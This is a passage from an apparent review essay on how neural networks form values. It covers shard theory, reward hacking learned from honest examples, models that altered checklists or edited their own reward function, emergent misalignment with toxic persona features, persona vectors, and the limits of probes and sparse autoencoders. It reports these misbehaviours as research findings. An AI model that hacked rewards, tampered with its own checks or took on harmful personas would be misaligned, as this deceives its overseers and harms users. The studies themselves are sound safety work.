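where $\text{stop}(h)$ has the same value as $h$ but blocks the training signal. The network's output is the same as before, but the example changes only the weights that feed the unmasked activations.

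The experiment used a five-by-five board with a diamond and a ghost. The designers want the agent to go to the diamond, but they can check whether it reached the diamond or the ghost only in some episodes. The agent can see in advance which squares they are checking. The designers can't express their goal as a reward function, because the reward in an unchecked episode can't depend on which square the agent reached.

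The agent has a diamond module, a ghost module, and a gate that mixes them. When a checked episode ends at the diamond or the ghost, only the module for that object learns from it. The gate learns to switch on the matching module. Unchecked episodes train the whole network normally. After training, the researchers use only the diamond module.

Another agent, trained for comparison, was penalized for reaching a ghost in a checked episode and rewarded for every other ending. It learned to avoid ghosts when the designers were checking and to go to nearby ghosts when they weren't. With 5% of squares under oversight, the diamond module did about as well as the comparison methods did with 30%. At 1%, it still performed better than those methods.

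The comparison agent's behaviour depended on context, but that isn't evidence for shard theory, because training rewarded exactly this behaviour. The two modules aren't evidence that networks form shards on their own either, since the researchers built them and decided what each should learn. Cloud and colleagues also warn that the method is sensitive to its settings and that a module won't always behave sensibly without the rest of the network.

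Routing some words also affects where a model learns related ones, and this side effect reveals more about how learning works. In a language model with 303 million weights, the researchers confined what the model learned from the word "California" to a single activation in each of the middle layers. After training, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also closely associated with those activations, although nobody had routed them there. In another experiment, the researchers routed 20 words related to viruses and genes, then deleted the part of the network that had learned from them. Even after some retraining, the model's error was 0.182 higher than before the deletion on hazardous biology text and 0.032 higher on ordinary text.

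Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a feature exists, it contributes to predictions on related examples and reduces their error, which leaves little for the rest of the network to learn. The equation for the output layer trained on raters' labels implies the same thing, because each update is proportional to the remaining error. As this explanation would predict, absorption didn't occur in a comparison method that switched on only one module at a time. Absorption is decent evidence for shard theory's assumption that training builds on the features a network already uses, though most accounts of how networks learn are consistent with that assumption.

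### Honest answers and suspicious reasoning

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether a model could learn to do this from examples that contained no hacks. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests each, one of them wrong. A program can pass every test only by including a special case for the wrong one, and the researchers counted any such special case as a hack.

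The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem, removed the hacks, and checked many of the rest by hand, which left 146 honest examples. They then deleted the encouragement to cheat from the prompt and trained the model on these examples. After training, it hacked more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before. When they left the encouragement in the prompt, training made it hack less.

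The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. Half of these passages mention the tests, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% point out that one of the tests is wrong. One passage raises the possibility of working around the incorrect results, then ends with a plan to write the correct program first. Training rewarded the honest program that followed and also reinforced the reasoning about cheating.

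Among other models trained on the same examples, GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a great deal to begin with, hacked less. In every model, though, deleting the encouragement led to more hacking than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from a related model's text even when the text seems unrelated to the trait, can't be the whole explanation.

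In a retrospective comment, Turner called the result a win for the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. He had suggested that perfect labels might still produce bad generalisation, though he admitted he hadn't predicted this particular effect. One critic objected that people had worried about systems earning high reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022. Another commenter thought this case was different because the thoughts of cheating didn't help earn the reward and only accompanied the honest answers. A third thought the good parts of shard theory mostly explain policy-gradient learning to people in AI safety, who needed the explanation.

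A more serious objection is that the researchers trained the model to reproduce its reasoning text as well as its programs, and the labels were perfect only for the programs. It isn't very surprising that a model trained to write about passing tests tries harder to pass them. Turner's claim is about internal computations, but a training update favours any internal change that makes the same words more likely, which may not strengthen the computation that first produced them. Training on the programs alone would help to separate the strengthening of that computation from the effect of learning to reproduce the reasoning, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable. One commenter guessed that most of the effect would then disappear.

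The researchers also used ordinary supervised training on selected answers, so the experiment isn't a direct test of reinforcement learning. They confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The result doesn't count against reward-seeking, since an interest in passing tests is close to an interest in reward. If anything, it suggests that designers could strengthen such an interest by accident.

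### When hacking spreads

Some kinds of reasoning, such as working out how someone will judge the result, help a model hack many different tasks, so reinforcing them in one task could lead to hacking in others. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) cites earlier work in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models on a series of tasks that were easy to game. Some of the models later altered task checklists to appear more successful, or edited their own reward function.

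Shard theory can explain this as a strengthened habit that became active in new contexts. But someone who thinks trained agents seek reward would predict it more directly, and editing a reward function is close to what Turner himself counts as reward optimisation. He claims only that trained agents mostly care about things other than reward, so how strongly this counts against his claim depends on how often it happens.

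*Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gamed tasks without any such training, by reflecting on their earlier attempts within the same context. Finding a hack in a trained model is therefore not enough to support either explanation, because reinforcement may not have produced it. A better test would compare the same model before and after training, on tasks with little in common except a visible score. A habit of writing special cases for tests should appear mainly in programming tasks, whereas a desire for reward should appear wherever the model can see a way to get it.

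### A definition that someone could run

None of these experiments used a precise definition of a shard. Pope and Turner had described a shard as a set of computations that similar rewards have strengthened, and in 2025 Jacob Drori proposed a way to turn that description into code. He treats computations as directions in the space of a network's weights, and counts two reinforcement events as similar if they change the weights in similar ways.

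His method would record the change $\Delta\theta_t$ that each update makes during reinforcement learning, and then train a sparse autoencoder on these changes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a set of directions $d_j$ and describes each input as a sum of only a few of them:

$$\Delta\theta_t \approx \sum_j a_{tj}\,d_j, \qquad \text{with most } a_{tj} = 0.$$

Each direction $d_j$ is then a shard, and the updates that use it form a cluster. An update can belong to several clusters, as it should if the boy's walk to the shop with a friend strengthens both his sweet shard and his friendship shard.

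The main obstacle is the amount of data needed to store the directions. An update to the maze network is a list of 3.5 million numbers, so 1,000 directions would take 3.5 billion numbers. For a language model with 8 billion weights, 1,000 directions would take 8 trillion. Drori suggests using only some of the weights, storing only recent updates, or compressing the directions. There may also be no small set of directions that describes the updates well. Drori is somewhat encouraged by a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning makes very sparse changes to language models.

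Drori called his choices somewhat arbitrary and suggested that someone should try the method, but no results seem to have appeared. Clusters alone wouldn't confirm the theory, because similar tasks tend to produce similar updates in any network. In the maze network, a stronger test would be to find a direction that the cheese-seeking updates share and subtract it from the trained weights. If the mouse then stopped seeking cheese, wherever the cheese was, but could still find its way to the corner, the direction would be a good candidate for a cheese shard.

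## Directions for preference and character in language models

The maze network learned from a single kind of reward. Developers train language models on hundreds of thousands of judgements about which of two answers is better, and also train them to play one character, a helpful assistant. Since 2025, several research groups have reported that a few directions in activation space account for much of what this training changes. People who argue that values are low-dimensional cite these results, but a direction could track human values, the preferences of the people who rated the answers, or only the character the model is playing.

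### Components of preference

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for directions of preference in 550,000 pairs of answers. People had judged some of the pairs, and GPT models had judged others. For each pair $i$, a network computes features $\phi$ for both answers. The researchers subtract the features of the rejected answer $y_i^-$ from those of the preferred answer $y_i^+$,

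$$z_i = \phi(x_i,y_i^+) - \phi(x_i,y_i^-),$$

and apply PCA to these differences. Each of the resulting directions $w_j$ can serve as a simple reward function, $w_j^\top\phi(x,y)$, and a weighted sum of them is a decomposed reward model. To fit the model to a new user, the researchers take a few of her comparisons and give each direction the weight

$$k_j = \frac{e^{-L_j}}{\sum_i e^{-L_i}},$$

where $L_j$ is the direction's average Bradley–Terry loss on those comparisons. Directions that predict her choices well get more weight.

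For comparison, they trained a single direction (a "head") on the same pairs in the usual way. With features from Gemma-2B-RM, a small reward model, the first principal component scored 0.735 on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and the trained head scored 0.733. A second test measures how well a model picks the better of two answers in a particular respect, such as humour. The best component often did much better on this test than the trained head.

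| Quality | Trained head | Best single component (index) | Random directions, fitted to 5 comparisons | Components, fitted to 5 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 (9 and 26) | 0.713 | 0.789 |
| Storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 (12) | 0.782 | 0.871 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 (12) | 0.920 | 0.953 |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 (34) | 0.907 | 0.907 |
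| Humour | 0.690 | 0.964 (9) | 0.907 | 0.975 |
| Average | 0.714 | 0.735 (0) | 0.848 | 0.900 |

The scores for single components are biased upward because each comes from the best of 100 candidates (50 directions, each with both signs), selected on the test data itself. Each quality has only a little over 80 test pairs, so the best of 100 candidates would score about 0.64 even if none carried any information. Chance alone therefore can't explain the score of 0.964 for humour, but it probably raised many of the scores.

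The last two columns are a fairer test because they use five comparisons to set the weights. Much of the improvement there comes from adapting to the user, regardless of the starting directions. Random directions achieve about 72% of the components' average gain over the trained head, which was not adapted to the user. The components have a clearer advantage with a larger reward model, Llama3-8B-RM, where they average 0.931, compared with 0.875 for the better of two sets of random directions and 0.844 for the trained head.

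Some components after the tenth are also useful. Most of the good ones have an index below 40, and accuracy kept improving until the model had about 100 heads. If judgements of chatbot answers are a good guide to moral judgements, the commenter who imagined that fewer than ten components would explain most of people's moral rankings was too optimistic.

Luo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a principal component should resemble a direction of preference. A trained head maximises the average of $\log\sigma(w^\top z)$ minus a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. If the differences average zero and $w^\top z$ is small, the best $w$ satisfies

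$$c\,\Sigma w = 2\lambda w,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the differences, so $w$ would have to be one of its principal components. They leave $c$ as an unspecified constant, but working it out gives $c = -\tfrac14$. Since $\Sigma$ has no negative eigenvalues and $\lambda$ is positive, the only solution is $w = 0$. This makes sense, because making the differences average zero removes any consistent way in which preferred answers differ from rejected ones, which is mainly what a head learns from.

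The raters' choices have little influence on the components. If every rater had preferred the other answer, every $z_i$ would change sign, but $\Sigma$ would stay the same because it depends only on products of two entries of $z$. The components describe how two answers to one prompt tend to differ, as a particular network represents them. Preferences come in afterwards, when someone picks the signs and weights. In Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM, earlier training on preferences had already shaped the features, so it isn't surprising that the largest difference between answers lines up with their quality. But the method doesn't depend entirely on such training. With features from an ordinary chat model, Gemma-2-9B-it, the fitted components scored 0.830 on RewardBench and the trained head 0.759.

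These results support the claim that preferences occupy a small subspace, perhaps 50 of 2,048 directions. The preferences come from raters, some of them machines, who compared pieces of text. The components are computed from differences between answers, and the analysis ignores who judged each pair, so they don't show how preferences vary between people.

### Four components in one small model

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared Llama-3.2-1B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. He ran both versions on 80 pairs of answers that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. He then copied the activations of one layer from the tuned model into the base model and measured how much this raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Copying from the middle layers had the largest effect, while random noise had almost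 none.

Chaudhury then split the tuned model's activations in one middle layer into components and copied only the largest four. The average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for copying the whole layer.

Zarncke quotes this result with the paper's statement that the four components hold about 15% of the variance, but the paper's table lists a variance ratio of 0.986. If 15% is right, a few minor directions produce nearly all of the effect. The table's figure would instead mean that the four components contain almost everything in the layer, so copying them should have almost the same effect as copying the layer. In either case, the components come from all the tuned model's activations, not from the changes that tuning made, so this method doesn't identify them as directions for preference in particular.

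Chaudhury's study is at most weak evidence that one model's adjustment to rater preferences takes up a small subspace. In a regression meant to show which layers matter, only layer 8 has a non-zero coefficient, and it is negative, so larger changes there went with smaller gains. The paper describes the tuning as supervised in one place and as direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons, in another. Chaudhury acknowledges that the evidence is narrow because it comes from one model pair and part of one data set.

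### A narrow lesson in bad behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after being trained to write insecure code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked it for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

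That example comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which covers eight fields of advice as well as code. In each field, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with either right or wrong answers. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions and counted replies that showed malice or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on right answers didn't raise the rate of such replies, but insecure code raised it to 17.7% and subtly wrong health advice raised it to 61.5%.

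The same thing happened when a reasoning model, o3-mini, was trained by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A grade carries far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues infer that general misbehaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. This is evidence that general misbehaviour has a short description relative to what the model has already learned, which is the kind of simplicity that easy value learning needs. However, the training specified a bad character, and human values may take more information to specify.

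An even smaller intervention can be enough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), citing work by Soligo and colleagues among others, reports that a single rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment. Such an adapter replaces a layer's weight matrix $W$ with $W + ba^\top$, so that for an input $h$ the layer computes

$$(W + ba^\top)h = Wh + (a^\top h)\,b.$$

The adapter can only change the layer's output along the direction $b$, whatever the input. If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $a$ and $b$ together contain 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each, while $W$ contains 16.8 million numbers. As with the direction for "elephant", a system without the rest of the model could learn nothing about good or evil from those 16 kilobytes.

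### Villains and sarcasm

To find out what the training changes inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions, or features, to describe its activations. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they call it the toxic persona feature. Steering the original model towards it made 57% of answers misaligned. Steering the misaligned models away from it reduced their misbehaviour, and the feature's activity alone separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Many of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satire, including parodies of bad advice.

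Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from the text it reads. Training on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, and those characters also behave badly elsewhere. After the training, o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes included references to playing a "bad boy" persona, which fits this account.

The researchers chose the ten features, out of 2.1 million, for their effect on a single score, so the small number doesn't by itself show that the subspace is very small. When they measured a dozen kinds of misbehaviour separately, no feature reproduced the pattern of any trained model. Steering with the toxic persona produced illegal recommendations in 54% of the relevant tests and no factual errors, while models trained on wrong advice got facts wrong in 61 to 92% of tests. Models trained on insecure code were more inclined to mention wanting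 control or to violate privacy.

Different training sets seem to affect overlapping parts of a network. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) estimated a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tuned models and looked for the attention heads involved, which move information between words. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that training shifts activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. They could also use the model's activations before training to predict which questions would get worse answers, which suggests that the relevant structure was already there.

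Emergent misalignment does not occur in every model, though. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and was more common in larger models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) considers the evidence for a stable internal signature limited. The shared direction is real in the models where several groups have measured it, but it represents a kind of character, and a person's values also include many preferences on which good and bad people have no reason to differ, such as where to keep the mugs.

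### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Researchers can also start from a named trait and look for its direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues, which take the difference between two average activations:

$$v_{\text{trait}} = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}.$$

For "evil", one average comes from answers the model gives when told to be evil, and the other from answers it gives when told to be kind. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues showed that narrow training shifts a model along such vectors far enough to account for emergent misalignment, but it criticises such explanations for relying on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals.

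The criticism is partly right, because whoever writes the two sets of instructions decides what the vector stands for. The difference between two averages is always a single vector, however complicated the trait, so finding one doesn't show that evil is one-dimensional. Later work extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the five main traits in personality psychology, and combined them by addition. Psychologists arrived at the number five by studying people, so it doesn't show how many traits a model has.

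In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to count the dimensions along which a model's roles vary. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from *consultant* and *gamer* to *ghost* and *hive*. They averaged the activations for each role and applied PCA to the averages. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance.

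This analysis counts factors of variation among fictional characters instead of survey respondents. Averaging removes most of the detail, as it does in the comparison of national averages from the World Values Survey. Each role's average covered up to 1,200 answers, so it kept little of what any one answer was about. The persona components accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6% of the variance in activations across 18,777 ordinary chat replies.

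The first component runs from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other. The models' normal assistant character sits close to the evaluators and consultants. The roles' positions along this component are very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. They are less similar on the second component, and on the third, one model has almost nothing in common with the other two. Different networks again seem to share the coarse structure but differ in the finer detail.

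Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the assistant's average activations minus the average over all the roles. To stop a model from drifting out of character, they cap its activations:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(v^\top h - \tau,\;0).$$

If the reading $v^\top h$ along the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$, the formula raises it to $\tau$, and otherwise changes nothing. The researchers tested this with prompts that ask a model to play someone willing to help with harmful requests. Without the cap, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89% of the time. Capping two models reduced their harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

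That result is useful for safety, but the axis measures how closely a model keeps to the assistant's job, not how good it is. *Angel* and *demon* are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers than one playing an angel. Across all the roles, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52).

Lu and colleagues steered base models, which have had no assistant training, towards the assistant character. The models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and as friendly and helpful. Assistant training therefore seems to build on characters the models had already learned from text. This supports the general idea of attaching behaviour to concepts a learner already has, although the concept here is a helpful professional and not what a particular person values.

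### Whether the J-space is a bottleneck

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described something that looks more like a narrow channel. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identifies the parts of a model's activations that it is in a position to put into words. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how a small change to the activations at position $t$ in a text would affect the model's final activations at that position and later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

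$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one vector for each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. Only about 25 of these vectors are strongly active at any moment. The J-space is the set of activations that one can build from so few of them.

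The J-space has an influence out of proportion to its size. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it. The vector for "soccer" was active just before the answer, and when the researchers swapped it for the "rugby" vector, the model answered "rugby". They also split the model's representations of many concepts into a J-space part, with only 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part brought the new word into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. This is much better evidence than Chaudhury's that the directions with the most variance need not be the ones that matter.

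Zarncke's argument requires a bottleneck with a fixed, short list of channels, like a scorecard with ten entries. The J-space has no such list. Its vectors outnumber the dimensions of the activation space and may span all of it, and the 25 active ones change as the model reads and writes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, recording which 25 are active takes about 330 bits, not counting their strengths. The J-space limits how many concepts the model holds ready at once, but not which ones. This sparsity also doesn't bring the saving that Yao and colleagues proved for preference learning, because their result requires the same few features to matter in every comparison.

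Most of the model's activity also bypasses the J-space, which never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations. Anthropic reports that with the J-space blocked, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. The J-space may therefore be a bottleneck for spoken reports and complex reasoning without being one for the model's goals. It contains whatever the model is thinking about, such as citrus fruit or a bug in some code, so its size doesn't measure how many things a person or model values.

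### Whether good behaviour spreads as far

If a little bad training can make a model bad in general, a little good training might generalize in the same way. The commenter who cited emergent misalignment as evidence for low-dimensional values raised this possibility, and OpenAI concludes that alignment "also generalizes strongly". In Wang and colleagues' study, 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of the model trained on insecure code from 17.7% to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5%.

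But GPT-4o had been a well-behaved assistant before it was trained on insecure code, so these examples may only have restored a character that had taken much more training to build. The recovery was also incomplete, since the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

*An Emergent Mirage* casts doubt on quick recoveries in general. In its experiments too, a few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, mainly because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the content, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. It isn't clear whether the same flaw affected the GPT-4o results.

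There is also reason to expect good behaviour to spread less than bad behaviour. OpenAI suggests predicting how training will generalise by asking what sort of person would excel at the training task. Few kinds of people would give plausible but harmful medical advice thousands of times, and most of them are unpleasant. Correct advice could come from a kind doctor, a vain one or one who is afraid of being sued. If all three would give the same answers, even a million examples would not distinguish between them, as with the kitchen recordings, and the model would keep whichever character it was already inclined to play.

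Mixed training sets give some support to this asymmetry. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but code had a similar effect only when three quarters of the training set was insecure. The earlier experiment, in which a model learned to cheat from honest programs, also shows that training on correct answers can produce the wrong trait.

Gurnee and colleagues provide better evidence that good behaviour can spread, using a training method they call counterfactual reflection. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but never trained it on how to act when uninterrupted. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted situations as well. Concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" had become active in those situations, and suppressing them largely undid the improvement. Because the researchers had supplied the principles,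 the model didn't have to infer the intended character from examples. A harder test would train a base model on correct advice in one field, with no other training in how to behave, and then check whether it treated people well in other fields.

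## Whether measured internal structure can be trusted

Most of the evidence that a few directions track preferences or character comes from probes, sparse autoencoders and steering. All three can produce convincing evidence of structure that a network doesn't have or doesn't use. Someone looking for a robot's concept of its owner's satisfaction would miss it entirely because of some of these mistakes, while others would only make its details less clear.

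### What the probe learned by itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up a skill that the network lacks. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much probes learn on their own. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on a control task, which randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags. "Mug" might always get tag 12 and "plate" tag 31. ELMo can't have learned these assignments, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

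| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely lowers its accuracy and makes it much more selective. The linear probe is more selective still, though it also memorised most of the random tags.

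*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone. If a network clearly encodes each word's identity, the probe can memorise the random tags more easily. Hewitt and Liang's own results are consistent with this. Their linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to extract from the first layer.

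Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them around the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying the activations from a given point in a model's reasoning will succeed. Success is more common at early points, so a probe could score well from the position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

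Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present in the network's activations. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention, such as the swaps of activations between mazes. If a probe can tell whether the cat is in the room, but swapping in activations from a scene with the cat never makes the robot move more carefully, the robot probably isn't using that information.

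Someone who wants to know what the robot already cares about needs a variable that influences its choices. Someone who wants to give the robot a new goal, as in Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search, could use a variable that the robot currently does not use, provided that it tracks what the new goal is about. A probe that has memorised its examples is no use for either purpose.

### Many explanations for one network

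More than one explanation of a network can pass the same causal test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A robot would need this function to lay a single place at breakfast when either the owner or her flatmate is at home, but not both. It could check whether anyone is at home and then rule out that both are. Or it could check separately for the owner alone and the flatmate alone. Both methods produce the same behaviour, but only the second has a variable for the owner being alone.

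The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could search it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit's neurons had 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched. Across both algorithms, they found 159 matches in which every intervention on the algorithm's variables had the corresponding effect in the network, with at least one such match for each algorithm.

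In further networks, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so models that learn a vast range of tasks may have fewer. But in a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the sparsest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one either. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but think that anyone who expects multiple interpretations to disappear at scale has to show why.

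The choice widens further if researchers allow complicated ways of reading a variable off the activations. In the method that Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined, a reversible function $\phi$ re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, and a block of those coordinates stands for one variable of the algorithm. To test the match, researchers take that block from a second input and convert back:

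$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\,[\phi(h_{\text{second}})]_{\text{block}},\; [\phi(h_{\text{first}})]_{\text{rest}}\,\big).$$

If the algorithm explains the network, the output should change exactly as the algorithm predicts. Most studies require $\phi$ to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, and under four further assumptions, any algorithm matches any network that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for every output, each layer has some setting that produces it. A powerful enough $\phi$ can then compute the algorithm's variable itself and select activations that give the required output.

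Their experiments tested whether language models could complete sentences correctly. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, so the model should continue with "Juana". With an eight-layer $\phi$, an algorithm for this task matched a language model of 410 million weights almost perfectly, both before training and at every stage of it, although the model could only begin to do the task after about 3,000 steps. The algorithm also matched smaller models that never learned the task.

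Linear maps distinguished these cases much better. They came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly tracked the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues therefore lean towards linear maps, but say they can't justify the preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a variable in a pre-trained language model that has a causal role and a non-linear encoding, so considering only linear maps may miss little for now.

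These results cast doubt on where a value concept is located as well as on its details. If a dozen other labels for some part of a robot fit equally well, a good fit is weak evidence that the part represents the owner's satisfaction. The labels may also disagree in new situations, as rival rewards that fit the same behaviour can. Choosing one label still doesn't settle which signals count as wanting. That question remains even for a fully labelled algorithm, because of the ambiguity between planner and reward.

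### Features that change with the seed

Sparse autoencoders are meant to list a network's features without anyone choosing the labels beforehand. If they do, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should produce nearly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder. Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B with a list of 131,000 features, and 42% for a much smaller model with a list of about 33,000. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so one training run can miss features that another finds. An older type of autoencoder produced more consistent lists.

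Whether this matters depends on which features fail to reappear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. With 16,384 features each and a less demanding test for a match, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features tended to respond to phrases, grammatical constructions and meanings, while the unstable ones more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing unstable features barely changed GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers compensated for their less frequent activation by removing four times as many of them as stable features.

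Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs span similar subspaces. But these subspaces have an effective size of around 60% of all the available dimensions, and any two subspaces that large would overlap a good deal. Better evidence of shared structure is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one run recognised them almost as well in another.

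The seed therefore seems to affect mostly fine detail. A broad, frequently used concept, such as whether somebody is pleased, should turn up in nearly every run, but a narrower one, such as the owner's attachment to her teapot, may not. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common.

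The usual quality scores would not have revealed this. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while fixing part of each one at random values or keeping it close to them. Descriptions of these autoencoders' features scored 0.87 for fit, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and targeted edits to the model's output scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. The description scores were often similar to those for a trained model, especially in larger models. But features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few particular words, while those in trained models became less tied to particular words in deeper layers.

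A readable description of a feature is poor evidence that a network has learned the concept. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o has better support because steering with it changed the model's behaviour. The feature may still not be one of GPT-4o's natural units, since partly random autoencoders also allow successful edits. But someone locating a value mostly needs to know whether the direction affects behaviour, and steering shows that it does.

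### Good behaviour from disordered parts

Researchers who look for a concept in a network usually assume that, if the network behaves well, it has one tidy representation of that concept. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) disputes this with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. The second has the same architecture, but it started from random weights and learned to copy the first one's output through ordinary training.

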